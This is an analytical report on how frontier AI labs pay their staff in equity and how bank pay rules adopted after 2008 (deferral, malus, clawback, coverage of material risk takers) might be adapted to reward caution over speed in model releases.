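# Designing AI lab employees' pay to support safety

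## How AI lab staff are paid and why it matters for safety

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and a lab sometimes has to decide whether to hold a model back. Most of these staff own stock in the company or expect to, so a decision to wait can cost the people who make it or argue for it a lot of money.

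Designing pay to support safety means changing its terms so that staff lose less money by being cautious, or also lose some by being careless. The main precedent is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that bonuses had rewarded bankers for risky deals well before the losses appeared, and they wrote rules on how banks may pay the people who take such risks. How much of this applies to AI labs depends on how they pay their staff now.

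### The parts of a pay package

Technology startups traditionally pay people a cash salary plus equity (a share in the ownership of the company) that becomes theirs over time, as Lessin describes in *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*. Early employees usually receive the equity as stock options and later ones as restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price set when the company grants it, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share at a later date for free.

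The worked example throughout is an invented employee with a salary of $300,000 and a grant of restricted stock units worth $2.4 million on the day of joining, vesting over four years. If the share price that day is $100, the grant is 24,000 units, and with monthly vesting 500 of them become shares each month. These numbers are not extravagant for the industry. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites a venture investor who put research scientists' grants at a late-stage startup at $2 million to $4 million.

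Five terms recur in any discussion of such pay:

- Variable pay is pay that depends on performance or company value, such as bonuses and equity, as opposed to fixed salary. The example employee's grant is worth $600,000 a year at the joining price, so variable pay makes up two thirds of a $900,000 package.
- Vesting is the point at which an employee gains a firm right to equity or deferred pay granted earlier. After one year 6,000 of the 24,000 units have vested, and the employee keeps those shares on leaving.
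- Deferral means holding back part of an award for a set period before it vests or the company pays it. A lab that awards a $100,000 bonus, pays $40,000 at once and pays the rest three years later has deferred 60% of it.
- Malus means reducing or cancelling pay that the company has awarded but that has not yet vested. If the lab learned after a year that the employee had hidden a failed safety test, it could cancel some or all of the remaining 18,000 units, provided the contract allowed this.
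- Clawback means recovering pay that has already vested or reached the employee. In the same case the lab would demand back the 6,000 vested shares or their value, which is harder, since the employee may have sold the shares, paid tax on them and spent the money.

Forfeiture means losing an award. At technology companies, this most often happens without any misconduct, when an employee leaves and loses whatever has not vested. A four-year grant therefore already spreads pay over about as long a period as many deferral schemes would, but it usually requires only that the employee stay, with no condition about safety.

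### Turning shares into money

Shares in private companies don't trade on an open market, so large private labs have arranged tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion.

The other route is a public listing, after which shares trade on an exchange. SpaceX listed in June 2026. OpenAI is now likely to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its initial public offering was the largest in history, with an offer price of $83 and a first trade at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

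Staff at a newly listed company can seldom sell all their shares at once, because they have usually signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time. Anthropic's lock-up was fairly loose. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says that up to 315 million shares could be sold that day, counting those of current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Further batches, which include other investors' shares, can be sold from four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and then in stages after each earnings report over the following year.

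The dates when employees can sell shares matter in designing a pay scheme because, once an employee has sold a share, its price no longer affects their wealth and the company can no longer cancel it through malus. Each tender offer or lock-up release therefore weakens both employees' financial incentive to move fast and the company's control over past pay.

### What the labs pay now

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fore. The comparable figure for Google around its listing in the early 2000s was about $250,000, adjusted for inflation. Salaries for many OpenAI roles start above $200,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay totaled around $6 billion, nearly half of the revenue the company expected in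 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, by contrast, holds no equity in OpenAI and took a salary of $76,001 in 2024.

British company accounts give firmer figures for one small part of OpenAI, its UK arm. It had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That included £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which cites the Guardian. Shares made up about two thirds of the total, the same proportion as in the worked example, though pay was much higher.

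The best evidence on pay at Anthropic covers the equity awards staff have accumulated rather than a single year's pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) took the counts of options and restricted stock units from the final prospectus and valued them at the $83 offer price. The pool averages $43.9 million per employee across about 5,300 employees, before tax and the roughly $5.2 billion that holders would pay to exercise their options. This average does not show what a typical employee has, because the company did not disclose how the awards are divided among staff, and early joiners presumably hold far more than recent ones.

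According to the same figures, about 1.03 billion restricted stock units had not met their service condition as of 19 November. At $83 each, they were worth about $85 billion. The company has promised this pay but not yet handed it over, so a malus clause could reduce or cancel it, if the award terms contain one or staff agree to add one.

Anthropic's top executives also receive much of their pay in stock. Citing a Reuters account of the then-confidential filing, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Amodei, the chief executive, earned $18 million for 2025, most of it in stock and options. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, earned $16.4 million. In July the company doubled each of their salaries to $1.4 million and committed to giving them more restricted stock units, some conditional on their staying and some on the company's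 listing. The listing is a commercial milestone, and Stanciuc mentions no similar award that depends on safety. The founders' existing shares matter far more to them than this pay, although all seven have pledged to give 80% of those shares to charity.

Anthropic also gives employees other than the co-founders an unusual class of stock, Class E, which, as the company describes it, votes only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights. Although this stock adds nothing to pay, it may matter for safety because of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that reading is right, people whose own wealth moves with the share price can override the disinterested trustees,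 so the terms of staff pay have some influence on how the company is governed.

The known figures for SpaceX, which includes xAI, cover the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that its listing at $1.77 trillion made thousands of current and former employees millionaires and left roughly 400 of them with stakes above $100 million. It is unclear how many of these people work on AI.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger listed companies, which makes their pay harder to see from outside. The only precise figure for Google is for Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, and it depends heavily on the measure used. His reported pay was $10.9 million, most of it for personal security. Stanciuc also gives a second official figure of $213.9 million, which counts changes in the value of unvested stock.

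When staff hold stock in a large parent company, their pay also depends less on any one model. Alphabet earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, so a six-month delay to a DeepMind model should move its share price by a smaller percentage than the same delay at Anthropic would move Anthropic's. The pressure this section describes is probably strongest at companies that do little except build frontier models.

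### The end of the waiting period

Technology startups have for decades used a one-year vesting "cliff" to retain employees, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). Under the usual four-year schedule, none of an employee's equity grant vests for the first twelve months, and then a quarter vests at once. OpenAI cut its waiting period to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping it. xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

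Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks "without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Walker puts more weight on competition for scarce researchers, and both reasons could well be true.

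OpenAI's reasoning about risks applies equally to a new hire who thinks a model is unsafe and has to decide whether to tell a senior manager, although OpenAI was presumably thinking of ambitious projects. Under a one-year cliff, the example employee would lose all 24,000 units if dismissed after eleven months. With no cliff and monthly vesting, 5,500 units, worth $550,000, would already have vested. Removing the cliff therefore gives some protection to employees who dissent early, and in explaining the change OpenAI conceded that the fear of losing unvested equity affects what people do at work. The drawback is that less pay remains subject to malus in the first year.

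### Pay rewards speed

Suppose the example employee is a risk evaluator, who assesses whether a model is safe to train, use internally or release. In their first weeks on the job, they recommend a long delay to the next model. The lab agrees, a rival gets ahead, and the share price falls 20%, from $100 to $80. The employee's 24,000 units lose $480,000 in value, about 19 months of salary.

That figure is the maximum for a grant at its original value. An employee who had sold each share as it vested would have 12,000 units left after two years and would lose $240,000. A rise in the share price before the delay would increase the loss. If the price had tripled to $300, the same 20% fall on a full grant would cost $1.44 million. Many people at Anthropic are in a similar position, since the average exercise price on outstanding options is $2.91 and the offer price is $83.

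The 20% fall is an assumption, and it may be high for a short delay. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month, and that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, EconoTimes reported. It still completed a record listing. On the other hand, a fall of that size is not unusual for a stock like this one. The shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, 27% below their first trade five days earlier, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Any estimate of how a half-year pause would affect the value of a lab with close rivals is guesswork.

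Suppose the lab releases the model on time and someone uses it to do $1 billion of damage to hospitals that have never dealt with the company. The employee loses money only if the damage lowers the company's share price, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

That route does exist, and it would be unfair to treat equity as a pure push towards recklessness. Staff who own stock have a direct interest in the company avoiding scandal and failure, more so than colleagues on salary alone, and they may watch each other's work more carefully because of it. A little arithmetic gives a sense of how far this goes. Let *d* be the fraction of the company's value that a delay would cost, *L* the fraction that an accident would cost, and *p* the chance of an accident that the delay would have prevented. Delay costs shareholders *d*. Release costs them *p* × *L* on average. On money alone,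 release looks better whenever

*p* < *d* / *L*

If a delay costs 20% of the company's value and an accident would wipe the company out, the threshold is 20%, so release raises the expected value of the employee's shares unless the chance of ruin is higher than that. If the accident would cost the company only half its value, the threshold rises to 40%. If the precaution costs only 1% and the accident would be ruinous, the threshold drops to 1%, and equity encourages care fairly well. The formula leaves out the damage to the hospitals, except for any part included in *L*. Equity therefore gives staff a reasonably good incentive to prevent likely accidents that would hurt the company badly, but a poor one to prevent unlikely accidents whose costs fall mostly on other people. These thresholds describe only the financial incentive, and staff may also consider other things when they decide.

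### Pay penalises raising an alarm

Everyone with a similar grant bears the $480,000 loss, whether they spoke up or not. An employee who raises an alarm also runs a risk that colleagues don't, of losing their unvested units because managers dismiss them or make the job unpleasant enough that they leave. The table shows both losses for the example employee, assuming a share price of $100 before any fall and that the employee has sold every vested share.

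| Time since joining | Unvested units | Loss if a delay cuts company value by 20% | Loss on dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24,000 | $480,000 | $2,400,000 |
| One year | 18,000 | $360,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Two years | 12,000 | $240,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Three years | 6,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 |

Dismissal costs the employee five times as much as the delay at every date. But it is less certain, and researchers in demand can often find another well-paid job, so the expected loss may be much smaller than the figure in the last column. Even so, the employee gains little to offset it. If the alarm proves right, the benefit goes to the public and the company as a whole, and an ordinary grant pays the employee nothing extra for having been right.

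A company can also use milder penalties. It can give a troublesome employee a smaller grant next time or pass them over for promotion, without giving a reason. A private company can also decide who takes part in a tender offer. Even vested shares can be at risk, as they were under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024.

Staff can lose money through a fall in the share price or through dismissal, and these risks need separate remedies. Paying risk evaluators in cash, as some people have proposed, would remove their loss from a fall in the share price, but an evaluator with a large deferred cash award could still lose it on dismissal. Guaranteeing that staff keep their unvested equity after raising a concern would address the loss from dismissal but not the $480,000 loss from a fall in the share price.

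## What bank pay rules since 2008 require and what they changed

Governments have gone further in banking than in any other industry in changing the terms of pay to reduce risk. Their reason is that bank executives have little incentive to consider the full cost of a failure when depositors and taxpayers bear part of it, as the economists Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna argue in research covered by Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016). Equity at AI labs has a similar problem, because the share price reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that the lab pays for it.

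After 2008, many officials believed bonuses had made the financial crisis worse. A bonus could not fall below zero, however much the deals behind it later lost. An official British report blamed bonus-driven pay in the City of London for "reckless and excessive risk-taking", according to the Bank of England's *Bonus regulation*. The US Federal Reserve was more cautious and called flawed incentive pay one of many factors in the crisis.

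### Did pay cause the crisis?

The best-known evidence against this view comes from *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010), which studied 95 US banks. It calculated how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price, and compared this with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. If the problem was that executives' interests had diverged from shareholders', banks whose chief executives had more at stake should have done better.

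Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse. After controlling for the bank's size, past returns and valuation, a stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity about 10.5 points lower. Stock options and cash bonuses, the forms of pay usually blamed, made no reliable difference.

The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their own shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. The median chief executive held stock and options worth about eight times a year's pay, and more than three quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales over the two years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that the executives took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders and themselves.

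In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that counting only what executives lost when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 leaves out the money they had already taken home. They added up what the top five executives at each bank received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
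|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Neither bank clawed back any of the bonuses. Each bank's long-serving chief executive had a paper loss of more than $900 million from the peak share price, but both executive teams still made a large net gain over the whole period. Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 lost most of their investment. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because they would have sold all their shares if they had. They argue that people who can cash out on short-term results have a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown later date. They leave open whether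 this incentive drove decisions at the two banks.

The findings behind these accounts are compatible, although Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the accounts as rival explanations. The chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had sold a lot of stock and still had a lot to lose. Their stakes, $1,062 million and $911.5 million, were the two largest in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz compare banks with one another, so they could not detect a fault in pay that all the banks shared. Bebchuk and colleagues examine two firms that failed and do not compare them with any that survived. The fairest reading is probably that pay gave bankers a motive to take too much risk, but that nobody has shown how much of the crisis this motive explains.

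Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is the more uncomfortable one for AI labs. Chief executives with large stakes in their banks were not more careful, or at least not in ways that helped in the crisis. They appear to have done what they thought shareholders wanted, and shareholders had welcomed the risks at the time. A lab that hopes stock will make its staff cautious is therefore relying on its investors to be cautious. The share sales at Bear Stearns and Lehman also have a parallel in the labs' tender offers.

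### From the 2009 principles to seven-year deferral

The international rules began in 2009, when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. G20 leaders committed to strong standards on pay that September. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) describes the main tools that regulators then adopted. Banks must defer part of a bonus, and reduce or cancel that part (malus) if large losses or misconduct come to light. Contracts must allow banks to take back bonuses already paid (clawback). Banks must also pay part of each bonus in their own shares or similar instruments, so that its value falls if the bank does badly.

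The European Union's fourth Capital Requirements Directive required banks to defer some pay and, from 2014, capped bonuses relative to fixed pay. A further directive, in force since 29 December 2020, led the UK to revise its rules again, according to Thorpe's *Remuneration*. These rules apply in full only to material risk takers, people whose work can materially change the bank's risk.

The UK adopted bank pay rules early, and for a time they were stricter than most countries' rules. Its 2010 code required banks to defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus, or 60% if the bonus exceeded £500,000, for a minimum of three to five years. Most banks chose three years. Half of both the immediate and deferred parts had to be in shares or similar instruments.

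In 2016 regulators lengthened the minimum deferral period to seven years for the most senior managers and five for certain other senior staff, and kept it at three for everyone else. Banks could claw back pay for up to seven years from all risk takers and, in some circumstances, up to ten from senior managers. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect the same year, gives each top manager named responsibilities and holds that person accountable for them. Because the two reforms affected the same people at the same time, the effects of the pay rules are harder to isolate.

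### The 2025 relaxation and a £1 million bonus

In October 2025 the UK loosened the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, now requires a minimum deferral of four years for all material risk takers who are subject to deferral. The final policy is in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025). Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. For a bonus of £1 million:

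- 40% of £660,000 is £264,000.
- 60% of the remaining £340,000 is £204,000.
- The bank defers £468,000 in total, which comes to £117,000 a year over four years if it vests in equal parts.

The banker can therefore receive £532,000 at once, but cannot sell any shares in that part for a year. Under the old rules, the bank had to defer 60% of the whole bonus, or £600,000, and a senior manager subject to the seven-year rule received none of the deferred part until the third year. The table shows the amount still unvested, and so still subject to malus, just after each anniversary. It assumes equal instalments under both sets of rules.

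| Years since the award | Old minimum for a senior manager | Minimum since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

When the money at risk in each year is added up, the new minimum exposes only about 39% as much as the old one did. That is a larger drop than the cut in the deferral period from seven years to four suggests. The shorter period accounts for the largest part of the drop, but allowing pay to vest from the first year and deferring a lower percentage also add to it.

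The PRA said a single, shorter period would be simpler and would help UK banks compete for staff, since most other countries with such rules use shorter periods. Its own analysis also found that 70% of bad outcomes had come to light within four years. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said the changes would cut red tape without encouraging the "reckless pay structures" that contributed to the crisis, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025).

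Some of the supporting rules may be more useful to a lab than the percentages. If an employee is under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut, the PRA expects the bank to freeze the vesting of all their awards until the investigation ends. A bank may also reduce awards for a year other than the one in which the failure happened. Otherwise, an employee could escape malus because the relevant year's bonus had been small or had already vested.

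The relaxed rules also let banks apply the shorter deferral periods to unvested bonuses from earlier years. A lab that promised long deferral could also face pressure to release old awards early, especially if its rivals had never adopted long deferral.

A bank bonus and a typical lab grant differ in timing. A bank decides the bonus after the year's work and then holds part of it back. The employee in the worked example already owns the equity for the first year's work when that year ends. The lab can still threaten to cancel the unvested units, but it offered those in return for work in later years. To copy the bank rule, the lab would have to hold back pay that the employee has already earned by working.

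### The American route

Much of the US effort to regulate bank pay remains unfinished. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required six federal agencies to write rules by 21 April 2011 against bank pay that encourages excessive risk. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but never completed them, as American Banker reports in *GAO*, an article on a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

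The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 revived interest in bank pay rules. A bipartisan group of senators proposed that regulators recover all or part of what a failed bank's executives had received in the previous five years. The Government Accountability Office recommended that the agencies finish the section 956 rule, but American Banker wrote that this was unlikely because the Trump administration had paused pending rules.

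Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act did produce a binding rule. Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, makes public companies adopt a policy for recovering pay from current and former executives. It works as follows:

1. The company finds an error in its past accounts and restates them. Both large and small corrections count.
2. It works out whether any executive received incentive pay in the previous three years that depended on the wrong figures.
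3. It recovers the difference between what the executive received and what the correct figures would have justified, whether or not anyone was at fault.

The rule also applies outside banking, so it now covers Anthropic and SpaceX as well as Alphabet and Meta. It has almost no bearing on AI safety, because releasing a dangerous model does not make past accounts wrong, and the employees who evaluate models are mostly not executives. Restricted stock units that vest with time alone also seem to be exempt, since employees do not earn them by hitting a reported figure.

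The rule has produced little even where it applies. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) reports the count of cases by Deep Quarry, a newsletter that tracks company filings.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that flagged a correction of past accounts | 289 | 235 |
| Companies that flagged a recovery analysis | 53 | 90 |
| Cases in which a company invoked its recovery policy | 2 | 8 |

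About one correction in thirty therefore led to a recovery in 2025. Four more companies were still working out whether they had to recover anything. For the first half of 2025, The Advisors' Blog's *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) gives Deep Quarry's count as 50 companies, while its *Clawbacks* (2026) gives 70 that flagged a recovery analysis. Recoveries were rare on either count, with only six in the first nine months of that year. The number of companies that flagged an analysis fell to 57 in the first half of 2026.

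The rule may be useful despite the low count. Many corrections are too small to change anyone's bonus, and executives who fear losing pay may check the accounts more carefully. Corrections fell by about 19% in 2025, but part of that fall probably reflects an unusual 2024, when many companies needed new audits after the SEC sanctioned their auditor, BF Borgers. We can't tell from these figures how much of the fall came from deterrence rather than ordinary variation.

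The SEC is revising its rules on pay disclosure. In May 2026 it proposed lighter requirements for smaller companies and no change for the largest, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). On 13 November it proposed a broader change that would focus disclosure on the chief executive and chief financial officer and require fewer tables. Existing requirements stay in force for now. If the SEC adopted the proposal in 2027, most companies would first have to comply in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

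Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that some participants at an earlier SEC roundtable complained that the clawback rule was hard to comply with. That rule, Rule 10D-1, is not among those the SEC lists for amendment in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), so the duty to recover pay would remain. However, the amendments would give outsiders less information about how listed labs pay executives other than the top two.

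### Did the rules make banks safer?

Regulators wanted less risk, which is harder to measure than deferral. The most relevant study, *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021), examines the UK's 2010 code. An earlier version, which Chicago Booth Review describes, used data on 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies between 2006 and 2012, and on chief executives of EU and US banks. The researchers compared how UK banks changed after the code with how companies not subject to it changed over the same years. If both groups faced the same economy, any gap that opened between them might be the effect of the code.

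The outcome measured was systemic risk, meaning how much a company adds to trouble in the wider financial system and how badly such trouble affects it. It rose after 2010 for both banks and other UK companies, but less for the banks. The earlier version also found that bank pay regulation in the UK and EU generally reduced risk, as measured by volatility and borrowing.

The code also seems to have had drawbacks. Chief executives left without being forced out more often at UK banks than at other UK companies, and pay contracts became more complex. Shareholders still appeared to approve of the code. Affected institutions' shares rose 5% in the three days around the announcement, whereas shares fell 2% on the EU's bonus cap. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to persuade investors to accept deferred pay, although bank shareholders were reacting to a rule that also applied to their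 bank's domestic rivals.

It is uncertain how much of the difference in risk came from pay. Yerramilli (2025), in a presentation of a later study, points out that other changes around the time of the 2010 code could confound the results. For example, regulators were also making banks hold more capital, which companies outside finance did not have to do. The code also introduced deferral, malus and payment in shares together, so even an estimate free of confounding would not show which of them worked.

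Yerramilli's own study uses the UK's removal of the bonus cap in October 2023. Fewer other changes happened at the same time, so the effect is easier to isolate, but the cap limited the size of bonuses, so a lab considering deferral can learn only a limited amount from the study. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that the cap did not make EU banks less risky and that, on some measures, their risk increased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) finds no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. That seems too strong given Kleymenova and Tuna's result, though it fairly reflects how little researchers have firmly established.

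Sakalauskaite and Harris review two other studies. Cerasi and colleagues (2020) compared countries that adopted the Financial Stability Board's standards with countries that did not, and found some evidence that top bankers' pay became more sensitive to risk where the standards applied. This suggests that the rules changed pay in the intended direction, which they would have to do before they could change behaviour. Harris and colleagues (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that malus curbed the incentive to take excessive risks. The experiment tests malus more directly than any of the bank data do, but its participants did not have several years of their own income at stake.

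Sakalauskaite and Harris used regulatory data on six large UK banks to study how the 2016 reform affected pay. The reform lengthened deferral for some senior staff but not for their colleagues. Total pay rose more for those with longer deferral, which fits the idea that banks had to compensate them for waiting and for the greater chance of losing the money.

The banks also seem to have partly made up for the longer wait by deferring less than they otherwise would have. Before 2016 they had deferred more than the rules required, by about 5% of bonuses on average. For staff with longer deferral, this extra portion nearly halved in 2016, which left a smaller share of their bonuses at risk.

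Promotions or the new Senior Managers Regime could account for some of the pay rise. Sakalauskaite and Harris looked separately at staff who had longer deferral but were not under the new regime, and found that their pay rose too. They could not observe promotions directly, so they do not conclude that deferral caused the rise. Still, people probably would not accept years of extra delay without more pay, and a lab should budget for that.

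There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. Kolm, Laux and Lóránth (2017) argue in *Bank Regulation, CEO Compensation, and Boards* that rules on bank managers' pay are very effective if the board leaves the important choices to the managers. The rules are less effective if the board makes those choices itself, because the board answers to shareholders, and changing the chief executive's bonus does not change what shareholders want. Similarly, even perfect incentives for an AI lab's safety staff would be less effective if the board could overrule them.

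### How far the record carries over to labs

The evidence from banks is strongest on whether such schemes are practical. Sakalauskaite and Harris's data cover 4,914 material risk takers in 2019 alone, more people than worked at OpenAI in 2025. Banks have used deferral and malus on this scale for more than a decade and still hire. Bankers accepted these terms, admittedly for somewhat higher pay, so it is hard to argue that skilled, highly paid staff never would.

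The evidence on whether the terms reduce risk is thin, but it leans towards a modest benefit. The review *Bankers' remuneration reforms and new challenges* concluded that research was still far from a full picture of how the reforms had affected bank stability. None of the studies above isolates the effect of clawback on risk at real banks. The trigger in Rule 10D-1 is a warning, because a company that recovers pay only after one narrow kind of event will seldom recover any.

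Bankers who disliked deferral also had fewer employers to move to, because the UK code covered all the country's largest banks. If only one AI lab adopts deferral, its researchers can join a rival that pays everything as it vests. Even the UK, which could enforce deferral by law, shortened its deferral periods partly because other countries had shorter ones.

Economists can also estimate a bank's riskiness from its borrowing and share price, and compare dozens of banks over many years. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and no market price isolates the chance that one of their models will cause a disaster. A lab could therefore run a deferral scheme for years without learning whether it had made anyone more careful.

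The requirement to pay in shares is the bank rule that transfers least well to AI labs. Deferring a bonus in the bank's own stock exposes the employee to the bank's later losses, as intended. At a lab, the same rule would increase a risk evaluator's stake in releasing the next model quickly, and that stake is already too large.

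## Choosing which employees the scheme covers

A lab first has to decide whose pay to put at risk. UK banks make the same decision every year, because the pay rules apply in full only to material risk takers and the PRA leaves each bank to identify its own.

### How a UK bank draws up its list

A bank automatically includes its directors, its senior management and the heads of its main business units. It also includes the heads of its control functions, the departments such as risk and compliance that check the rest of the bank. It then applies tests of role and authority. Under the PRA's rulebook, employees count as material risk takers if they meet any one of several criteria, including these:

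- They manage a function such as legal affairs, information security or the pay policy itself.
- They can take, approve or veto a credit exposure worth at least 0.5% of the bank's core capital and at least £4.5 million, or they vote on a committee that can.
- They can approve or veto a new product, or they vote on a committee that can.

These criteria are a minimum. In its October 2025 supervisory statement, the PRA said banks should add anyone whose work lets them expose the bank to a material level of risk. It gave the example of foreign exchange traders, some of whom have no formal risk limit but can still do serious damage.

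The bank uses pay only to prompt a review. It considers whether to add any of the previous year's top 0.3% of earners whom the other tests missed. The person in charge of the bank's risk controls, usually the chief risk officer, oversees these decisions. The bank must also record why it left someone out and who made that decision.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) originally wanted this officer to help design the method. Some banks replied that this was too operational a task, and the final policy requires the officer only to oversee it, according to the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025). The same reform removed the other pay thresholds and let banks exclude high earners without asking the regulator.

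Material risk takers are exempt from deferral and several other rules if their variable pay is no more than 33% of their total pay and their total pay is no more than £660,000. One respondent asked for a 40% limit, but the PRA refused because people who depend heavily on bonuses may have more reason to take imprudent decisions. This exemption would apply to few lab employees. On a salary of $300,000, anyone with more than about $148,000 of variable pay fails the 33% test, and the employee in the worked example gets $600,000 of variable pay.

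The PRA also has a rule for people who hold a covered role for only part of the year. If the example employee held such a role for 122 days, a bank would apply the rules to 122/365 of the year's variable pay, or about $201,000. Banks usually don't have to defer pay for anyone who held the role for three months or less. A lab should probably not copy that exemption, because someone who joins a launch team for less than three months can still approve a dangerous release.

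### Finding the equivalent roles at a lab

Most of the bank tests have a fairly natural counterpart at AI labs. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief could copy them. A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing.

| Bank test | Closest role at a lab |
|---|---|
| Director or senior manager | Chief executive, heads of research and product |
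| Can approve or veto a large loan or trade | Approves a training run, sets its compute budget or can halt a job |
| Can approve or veto a new product | Sets the release date or votes on the release |
| Manages information security | Controls who can reach the weights |
| Heads a control function | Heads model evaluations or signs the risk report |
| Can expose the firm to material risk in another way | Can let AI agents operate outside a sandbox |

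Banks can state the size of a risky decision in pounds, but a lab needs another measure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists three actions that an independent supervisor should be able to stop: starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. A lab could use the same list to decide which employees have enough authority to be covered. The paper adds that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A scheme that covered only the people who attend the release meeting would miss those who make the earlier decisions.

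The people on the list should not all have the same terms. It helps to separate three groups:

- Decision makers can approve, delay or reject a training run or release. The scheme should put their pay at risk if they go ahead recklessly.
- Risk evaluators should lose pay for hiding or distorting a safety result, but not merely because a model they cleared later caused harm, or they will have a reason to clear nothing. Banks likewise have to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives and not for the results of the business they check.
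- Contributors build the model but cannot approve it. They should answer mainly for their own conduct, such as bypassing a safeguard.

Bank rules treat the power to veto like the power to approve. At a lab, the power to halt a job may belong to an engineer on a night shift, and penalising that engineer for a mistaken halt would discourage the behaviour the scheme is meant to encourage. People who can only stop something are better treated as risk evaluators.

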